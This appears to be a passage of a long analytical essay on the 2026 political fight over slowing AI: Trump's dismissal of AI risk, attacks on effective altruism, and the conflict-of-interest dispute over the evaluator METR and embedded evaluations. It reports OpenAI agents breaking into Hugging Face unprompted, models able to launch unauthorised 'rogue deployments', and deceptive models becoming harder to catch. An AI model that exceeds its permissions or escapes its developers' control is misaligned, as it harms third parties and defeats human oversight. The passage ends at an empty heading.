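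On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. His other reason was that in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that leading companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

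Trump answered on Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, by calling people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. He went much further in his posts on Monday 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Walker's *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* (2026) reports that he also used the words "treasonous" and "traitors" for people who warn about AI. He put the warnings in the same class as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The posts were a clear party cue. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Mike Johnson, the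 Speaker of the House, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

Trump argued his case by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that companies sometimes ask for rules they expect to gain from. Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation in 2009, over the objections of rivals who thought the law would protect its market lead. Sacks makes a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing Amodei of seeking rules that would enrich the company. That doesn't fit very well with Trump's charge that the industry's leaders are seeking rules that would ruin their own companies.

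The administration's more serious argument is that the American lead over China will shrink if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could gain time for safety research without giving up that lead. Whether it could depends on how large the lead is and whether China would reciprocate. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Reasonable people can oppose a slowdown on these grounds without thinking the danger is a hoax, and the administration has not consistently acted as if it were one. In the same posts, Trump boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his Commerce Department had agreements to test new models for national security risks.

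Also on Monday, an X account in the name of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Three days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a meme campaign in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy. Whoever designed the images, the department published the slogan under its own name, so nobody has to trace its source through consultants and vendors, as Johnston did with Acutus.

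Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei over military uses of Claude, told Fox News that the safety movement had grown out of a "deep-rooted ideology", which he called "pretty dystopian". The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in two courts and had lost in one of them less than three weeks earlier. Forlini presents these remarks alongside Hegseth's February complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric", which was aimed at Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was making the same criticism of concern about AI in general.

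### The memo

On 24 September Curi and Caputo reported that a memo had begun circulating in the White House that week. A political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it for the president to read. The adviser described effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement and placed Amodei at its foundation.

The claim that Dario Amodei was one of the people who "built" effective altruism's network is the easiest to check, and it is wrong as stated, because the movement began with Ord and MacAskill at Oxford. The adviser had more evidence for what the memo calls "the Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy, and several of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda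 Askell, a philosopher who helps to shape Claude's character, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Those answers don't settle much, since people can decline a label and still have close ties to those who use it. It would have been fair to write that Anthropic's leaders have close personal ties to effective altruism.

The adviser also wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The movement did help fund and staff the field, but the claim exaggerates its role. Altman's and Musk's warnings did not result from Coefficient Giving's grants, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of what anyone thought of the movement. The claim is still somewhat relevant to AI risk, because outsiders should check a close-knit field's estimates of catastrophe.

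Most of the memo concerns the movement's other priorities, which the adviser summed up as "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", with "possible machine minds" ahead of Americans. Each item starts from something real:

- Many effective altruists give their money abroad, because a donation prevents more deaths where malaria is common. They count a foreigner's life as equal to a citizen's. Plenty of Americans would reject that, but it does not put foreigners first.
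- Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of shrimp. It is a small cause beside global poverty, and nobody has to choose between shrimp and families.
- Philosophers argue in earnest about the weight that longtermists give to future people, and the answer affects how much a society should spend to prevent extinction. It matters less to Coxon's warning, which was about this decade and therefore about people who are already alive.
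- Some members of the movement think that AI systems may one day deserve moral consideration. A conservative who finds that alarming is objecting to a position people actually hold, and it could affect AI law. It has no bearing on whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

The adviser added abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo note that the memo does not tie the list of offending ideas directly to Amodei or Bankman-Fried. The items seem to have been included because of how a conservative reader would feel about them. One source close to the administration was frank about the political purpose, telling the reporters that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with the president's agenda. A president may want to know that about the head of a large company, but it would not help him decide whether to require tests of the company's models.

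### Ten thousand posts

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project watched the backlash on X for several weeks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September, Johnston (2026) tries to work out whether it was honest scepticism about a well-funded movement or a campaign coordinated by the AI industry, its super PACs and the White House.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, and criticizing METR, which Amodei had named in his essay as a possible embedded evaluator. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but according to Johnston, each spiked immediately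 after Coxon resigned.

Many of the busiest accounts belonged to overlapping political and business groups. Johnston names the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three groups that oppose regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concludes that people with a stake in keeping AI unregulated did much to produce and spread the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, and that the accusation applies to them as much as to the people they accuse.

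That is well supported as a claim about interests, because the posts and most of the connections are public. Someone who read in September that safety advocates were tools of billionaires would have been better informed if they had also known that the person posting it worked for a super PAC with billionaire backers.

The study is much weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative, so his sample cannot show what share of all the critics had ties to the industry. If 40 of 60 loud accounts had such ties, the criticism would look like an industry operation, but that would be misleading if thousands of smaller accounts with no ties were posting the same thing. A keyword search for "doomer cult" will also catch people who quote the phrase to object to it.

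The spike is also hard to interpret because Coxon's posts were among the most widely seen of the year, and nearly everyone who follows AI commented on them. If posts about AI of every kind rose tenfold that week, attacks on AI safety could have risen tenfold without anyone organising them. A venture capitalist and a White House adviser who both dislike regulation will also dislike the same essay, without needing to coordinate. The useful comparison would be with safety advocates' posts over the same days, which presumably increased too.

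Evidence of coordination might be a payment, a shared draft, or several accounts posting nearly the same words within minutes. Model Republic came closer to this in November, when it found an influencer who had disclosed payment from Build American AI during a different campaign. That makes it more plausible that some of September's posts were also paid for, but it doesn't show that any particular one was. Johnston suspects that someone planted certain tabloid articles, but this has not been established. He is also a party to the dispute, though he concedes that AI safety groups are numerous and well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

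### Was the slowdown planned?

The critics' best argument starts from that concession and does not depend on the point about shrimp. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it. As Fortune (2025) reported, she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A member of Congress who hears the same warning from ten organisations in one week may take it for ten separate judgements. If three donors fund most of those organisations, and the staff have worked for one another, the repeated warning is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgements would be.

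On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published an article applying this reasoning to the summer's events. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It claims they exploited the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation, and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help slow automated AI development.

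The article reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. It says Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Hedley later became a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, and now advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The article also says Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political committee that gets most of its funding from a group backed mainly by Anthropic.

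Wang also points to how quickly Congress acted. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. These rankings combine donations from employees and company committees, since companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress. A voter would still want to know about them.

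Some of this is persuasive. Effective altruists did help to organise the letter, and its organisers were ready to act when an accident gave them an opportunity. Amodei adopted the letter's title as his slogan and linked to the letter in his essay. This is evidence against the idea that the calls for a slowdown came independently from every part of the industry.

The ties and dates do not show that the campaign was "premeditated", which is a stronger claim. Nobody has suggested that effective altruists made OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Campaigners of every kind keep draft bills ready and bring them out after an accident, as gun control groups do after a shooting. The letter's organisers did not hide their part in it, since Wang quotes the acknowledgement of support from two nonprofits. Some of the ties are also weak. Anyone can open an account on the forum, and FTX collapsed in 2022,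 before Hedley became a director at Longview. Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to train people who want less of it. To show a plan, the *Stanford Review* would need evidence such as a message or strategy document from before July that set out what the network meant to do.

Coxon's own case does not fit a staged campaign well. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), he gave up his stock options two months before they would have vested, when the company was about to sell shares to the public. He told Axios that he left because of safety and competitive pressure. Giving up the options counts against the idea that he resigned for profit, but it doesn't prove that he acted alone, since people sometimes give up money for a cause that others have organised.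 Advocates could also have "exploited" his resignation without having had anything to do with it.

The *Stanford Review* and Model Republic therefore relied on much the same kind of evidence. Each found people with shared funders or employers, saw them respond to the same events within days, and suspected a plan. A reader who finds this evidence convincing against one side should find it about as convincing against the other. In both cases, it is good evidence that the people involved had interests they should disclose.

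### Critics outside the industry

The White House and its allies presented the quarrel as one between patriots and a left-wing cult, but many people on the left disliked effective altruism as much as they did. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI, told its readers not to glorify Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. It quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who has called effective altruism "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics", and complained about the movement's interest in rights for robots. The White House memo made two of the same complaints from the right. The eugenics charge concerns the movement's intellectual origins. Historians can argue over those, but they don't determine whether people who hold the movement's ideas today have tested a model properly.

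Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, had a more practical objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf asks whether such an industry should be allowed to police itself.

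Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. Amodei proposes that competing companies agree to limit the rate of progress, and admits that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. In most industries, an agreement among the leading firms to improve their products more slowly would be a matter for the competition authorities. Such an agreement could also preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic at or near the top. Amodei answers that outside evaluators would check what the companies do and that governments should make the arrangement binding. Whether that is enough depends on who chooses the evaluators and who can overrule them, and people who don't dislike effective altruism can raise both questions.

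The backlash also included people with no known tie to the industry. Johnston names Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". He also names a few commentators on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and was even ruder about their views on AI safety. That donor had a financial interest, having invested in an AI company.

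Conservatives were divided too. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The same article repeats the complaint that safety groups hire just enough Republicans to look bipartisan while their staff, donors and agenda remain "overwhelmingly Democratic". The complaint may be true of some of the groups, but it does not explain why Bannon signed a request that the president's own advisers oppose.

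AI companies have sometimes promoted their products by warning about how powerful they are, which lends some support to the view that the danger is mostly hype. Coxon had less to gain from such a warning than his former employer did. The July break-in is harder to explain as hype, because OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of its own agents and that they had broken into someone else's computers. The admission made the agents sound formidable, but few companies would choose to promote their products that way.

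## The attack on the evaluator METR

Amodei's September essay mentioned METR only in brackets, as an example of the outside evaluators who should get "employee-like access" to AI companies. Three days later, the *New York Post* called METR's staff "woke elitists", and other conservative outlets and X accounts soon joined in.

### Why METR was a target

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and split off around the end of 2023. It is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. In 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. That summer two METR researchers,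 Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

This record made METR an obvious candidate to work inside AI companies. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", because companies are unlikely to slow down unless they can check that their competitors are slowing down too. Anyone who opposed a slowdown therefore had a reason to discredit the evaluators.

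The first detailed attack was about money. On 14 September, Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR depended on the value of Anthropic's shares and asked Congress to investigate. The *Post* article, Barrabi's (2026) *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, followed the next day. Barrabi wrote that METR claimed to be independent but had its roots among leading effective altruists.

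The labels then spread quickly. Bolt (2026) covered the story for the conservative site Townhall in *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI*. On X, Eagleman (2026) called METR a "far-left Effective Altruism outfit" in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*. Crozier's (2026) Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the charge to other groups that warn about AI. On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, compared METR to researchers who study disinformation.

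### Housemates and spouses

Eagleman wrote that METR's roster included Amodei's "old housemate" and "that housemate's wife". The housemate is Christiano, and the two men did live together. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others, and he later sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic until 2024.

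Karnofsky's career is just as awkward for METR. He used to lead the main funder of METR's parent organisation. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help shape its safety strategy. METR examines Anthropic, and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, helps run the company.

But METR lists Cotra, not Christiano, among its technical staff, and Cotra's closest tie today is to OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Christiano, Cotra's husband, recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. If the marriage biased Cotra's work, the bias would presumably now favour Anthropic's main competitor. The *Post* and its followers attacked METR as Amodei's friends, so the tie to OpenAI doesn't help their case much, but it matters a good deal for the Hugging Face investigation, which was about OpenAI.

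A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That is relevant, but it leaves open when OpenAI first approached Christiano and whether Cotra knew about it while still investigating the company. The investigators published their findings in late August, and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September; boards rarely recruit a member in two weeks.

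Critics are largely right that METR draws its staff from effective altruist circles. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that several of its prominent employees used to hold prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving. People also move between METR and the AI companies. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had just left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials told her that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to test its models. They are right, but such people may also be reluctant to embarrass their former colleagues.

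### Open borders and "censorship"

The *Post* wrote that METR's people believe in open borders. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attributes that view only to METR's chief executive, so the *Post* seems to have extended one person's opinion to the whole staff. Even if everyone at METR held that view, it would not affect their ability to count how many tasks an AI agent completed.

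"Far-left" is harder to justify. METR's donors include large American foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. "Globalist" is slightly more justified, since METR also earns a little money by advising the European Union's AI Office, which an American might reasonably want to know. The *Post* also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried's early investment in Anthropic, but FTX's bankruptcy estate has since sold the shares, and they have no bearing on METR's tests.

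The Foundation for Freedom Online argues that people who once policed speech on social media are moving into AI safety, where they will present themselves as neutral experts and end up controlling what AI systems may say. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning or restoring Donald Trump's account. These included delaying his posts by seven days and making readers watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing posts that broke the rules. OpenAI later appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on grants for public participation in AI rules.

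Conservatives can fairly dislike those proposals, and AI companies do have to decide how a chatbot should talk about politicians. But the foundation gives no indication that Ovadya has ever worked for METR, which studies whether AI agents can carry out long tasks and escape human control. It links the two on the grounds that both involve unelected experts with influence over technology, a description that also fits the engineers who certify aircraft.

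Its better point is that if governments ever gave embedded evaluators a say over which models companies could release, a private nonprofit would hold real public power, and voters couldn't remove its staff. METR has no such power now. The foundation presents METR's link to the RAND Corporation as a government tie because RAND gets more than half its money from Washington, but the link matters more because some of METR's own money came through RAND.

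### From Moskovitz's shares to METR's budget

Bass's argument starts with Dustin Moskovitz, who put his Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. The shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and they now make up most of what the foundation owns. Good Ventures, Bass says, pays for most of the AI safety field, including the organisations that fund METR. Bass concludes that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic, and so "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

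The starting figure of $500 million matches the one the Washington Examiner gave for the stake when Moskovitz moved it to charity in 2025. The later figure of $7.7 billion is plausible. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Fortune wrote about Karnofsky in February 2025, so $500 million would have been roughly 0.8% of the company. The same share would be worth $7.7 billion if Anthropic were worth about $925 billion, and by September 2026 Gyges was calling it a trillion-dollar business. New investors usually dilute existing ones, so the real sum could be somewhat lower.

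This only checks the order of magnitude. American private foundations must publish tax returns that list their investments, but a return for 2026 would not normally appear before 2027. Until then, any value for the stake in mid-2026 is an estimate, and so is the claim that it makes up most of the foundation's assets.

If Bass is roughly right, the shares could pay for more than seven years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the 2026 rate of about $1 billion a year. Moskovitz no longer stands to get richer from them, but how much his foundation can give away depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

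The funding chain is much weaker at METR, which does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as donors. Open Philanthropy gave ARC about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. According to Gyges, METR has since mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved knew where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that includes the RAND grant, Coefficient Giving indirectly supplied about a seventh of the total.

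Bass could have drawn a shorter chain of connections from METR's own list of donors. The list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. If they have kept their shares, two of METR's donors have a direct interest in a company that METR assesses. Neither is known to have tried to influence METR's findings, but readers should be told about the possible conflict of interest.

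None of this means that METR works for Anthropic. A donor who holds shares may want the company to do well and still want to know whether its models are dangerous, and METR has other donors if one is displeased. Bass's theory is also hard to test. He says that METR's dependence on the shares makes it go easy on Anthropic, but also that the same money funds exaggerated warnings about AI, so a mild report and an alarming one would both seem to confirm his theory. A narrower version can be tested by checking whether METR treats Anthropic better than it treats other companies, as it should if the money matters.

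### METR's rules and their gaps

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it now also refuses donations from their employees, including gifts made at an employee's direction. This closes the most obvious way for a company's staff to fund their own evaluator. In an earlier appeal for donations on an effective altruism forum, METR had said it would accept employees' money as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding.

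In the same appeal, METR acknowledged that free use of the companies' models, which it still accepts, was a conflicting incentive. Some of this use is unavoidable, because an evaluator must run a model to test it. But several companies also gave METR free access for research unrelated to any particular evaluation. Gyges points out that these companies mainly sell tokens, and thinks METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator that relies on a gift of that size might be reluctant to risk losing it.

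To judge a personal conflict of interest, METR staff are to write it down in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have materially less trust in the assessment, according to the METR policy quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). It is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it. Outsiders may not know enough to answer it themselves, because METR sorts information about its funding and its relations with AI companies into six levels of secrecy (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

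Bak-Coleman thinks the problem is the whole network. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations share donors, former staff and board members. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about oil companies if the groups checking them were funded by charities whose donors had invested in oil. Most people would be suspicious, probably with good reason. They would still want to know what the groups had found, and whether anyone without those ties had the skill to check the findings.

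The forum's own standard for independent evaluations is called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticizes the AEF-1 checklist for covering only whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the four years before an author submitted a paper.

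This gap mattered during METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, when one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment, which was technically correct. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the talks, but it could simply have taken that person off the assessment. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his earlier job.

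### How auditors and bank examiners would fare

Amodei justified embedding evaluators by pointing to banking supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Eagleman used a similar comparison against METR, writing that the government would shut down a bank that hired its friends as auditors. The rules for bank supervisors and auditors are more mixed than either comparison suggests.

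METR is stricter about pay than an accounting firm. American public companies pay their own auditors, and the law tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest with licences, inspections and the threat of lawsuits. Some evaluators would like to move towards being paid, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. METR avoids that conflict of interest by refusing cash, but it does use free tokens. Bank examiners face a stricter rule because, as public officials, they may accept only trivial gifts.

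METR would do worse under the rules on family and jobs. An auditor cannot examine a public company while married to one of its directors, so under that rule Cotra could not audit OpenAI now. Auditors must also step aside while discussing a job with a company they audit, so the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job would have had to leave the assessment. A federal examiner who stayed on during such talks could be breaking the law. Christiano's old ties to Amodei would matter less because he does not work at METR.

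It is less clear when friendship is a conflict of interest. Gyges says that accountants would usually have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, or if their managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. METR disclosed in one report that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A large accounting firm can replace a conflicted partner with someone who has no ties to the client. That would be much harder for METR, which told the press that it had about 35 employees.

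Gyges also has a point about Anthropic's power over METR, and probably should not have ranked it last among the objections. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners and a public company must have an audit whether it likes its auditor or not. Better conflict-of-interest rules would not solve this problem, because an evaluator with no friends in the industry and no donors who own shares would be in the same position.

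But Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" and METR complicit in it. Amodei also called for governments to make the arrangements binding. METR had explained years earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it audited companies or gave meaningful oversight. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, was also concerned that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted standards, while METR is still working out what the standards should be.

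### Has METR favoured Anthropic?

METR's published work gives little support to the idea that it protects Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the Frontier Risk Report concluded that models at all four companies, including Anthropic, had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which an AI system runs copies of itself without permission. Another METR study found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them, an unwelcome finding for a company that sells such tools.

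A review from October 2026 is less useful as evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Still, an author who knows that the company under review can block publication may choose milder words from the start, and readers would have no way to tell.

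The November reports came out under better terms but at a more sensitive time, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator trying to protect the share price would have had good reason to leave out the point about the threshold.

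METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second report from that day, discloses a more serious problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is respectable, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe the missing evidence in general terms. But readers can't check that evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, which makes the housemates, the job talks and the donors more important.

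The available reports show no obvious favouritism towards Anthropic, but they cannot rule out a subtler kind, such as giving a friend's explanation the benefit of the doubt. Testing for that would require giving a second evaluator, with different donors and friends, the same access and comparing the results.

### The White House and the Hawley hearing

Some people in the government shared the complaints about METR. On 18 September Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. The White House preferred the industry to police itself. One official said the companies had not agreed on what they wanted, and could slow down their own models if they thought things were so desperate.

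The proposed alternatives had conflicts of their own. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would make every evaluator a competitor. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Self-policing, which the White House favoured, would leave evaluation to people who own shares in the company they are evaluating and depend on it for their salaries. If a marriage or a donor's investment makes an evaluator untrustworthy, employment by the company seems no better.

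The label seems to have mattered less in Congress. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra would brief senators from both parties on 16 September, the day after the *Post* article, at the invitation of Sanders, a socialist. Two weeks later, METR's president testified at the invitation of a prominent conservative senator.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee, had already opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the investigation by METR and Redwood as incomplete and limited in scope, and reported that Hawley had sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Hawley responded to the gaps in what the public knew by demanding more information from OpenAI.

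The hearing, on 30 September, was called "Rogue AI". Altman declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified. His stated aim, in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, was to give policymakers reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. The other witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the future of AI. Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, recounts his warning that the tools for catching deceptive models were getting worse.

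Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their agents cause, telling the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. His example shows that a Republican could still work with METR after the attacks, but he is one senator and had criticized technology companies for years, so it doesn't show that many Republicans would.

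The break-in had also exposed the limit that Gyges listed last. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the break-in only with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony in serious AI incidents, and suggested that it work with groups such as METR. This would keep the expertise that the critics distrust but put it under officials whom voters can indirectly remove.

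### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies went ahead, and on 15 October Anthropic gave a team from METR roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised that METR would publish its own results. It gave up its veto but kept the right to require redactions in certain narrow categories, which three weeks later turned out to cover most of the best evidence. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

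Anthropic's announcement also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The administration had therefore accepted outside evaluation in principle, regardless of what some of its officials thought of the available evaluators.

Anthropic itself chose METR, so "handpicked" was the most accurate word in the *Post*'s headline. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The criteria are less clear about donors who own shares, or evaluators who hope to work at the company. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has few obvious links to effective altruism, but its business partnership with Anthropic gives it a commercial reason to please the company.

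In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The choice of METR again raises the question of Christiano's seat on the foundation's board. Goodfire has a different conflict because, as Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, OpenAI's closest competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. The forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose this but would not disqualify it. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines: a doctor with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

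## AI super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation had been campaigning against each other in congressional elections for months when METR's evaluators began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. A super PAC can do more damage than a newspaper article that embarrasses an evaluator, because it can spend millions of dollars to end a politician's career in a way that other politicians notice.

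### Who paid

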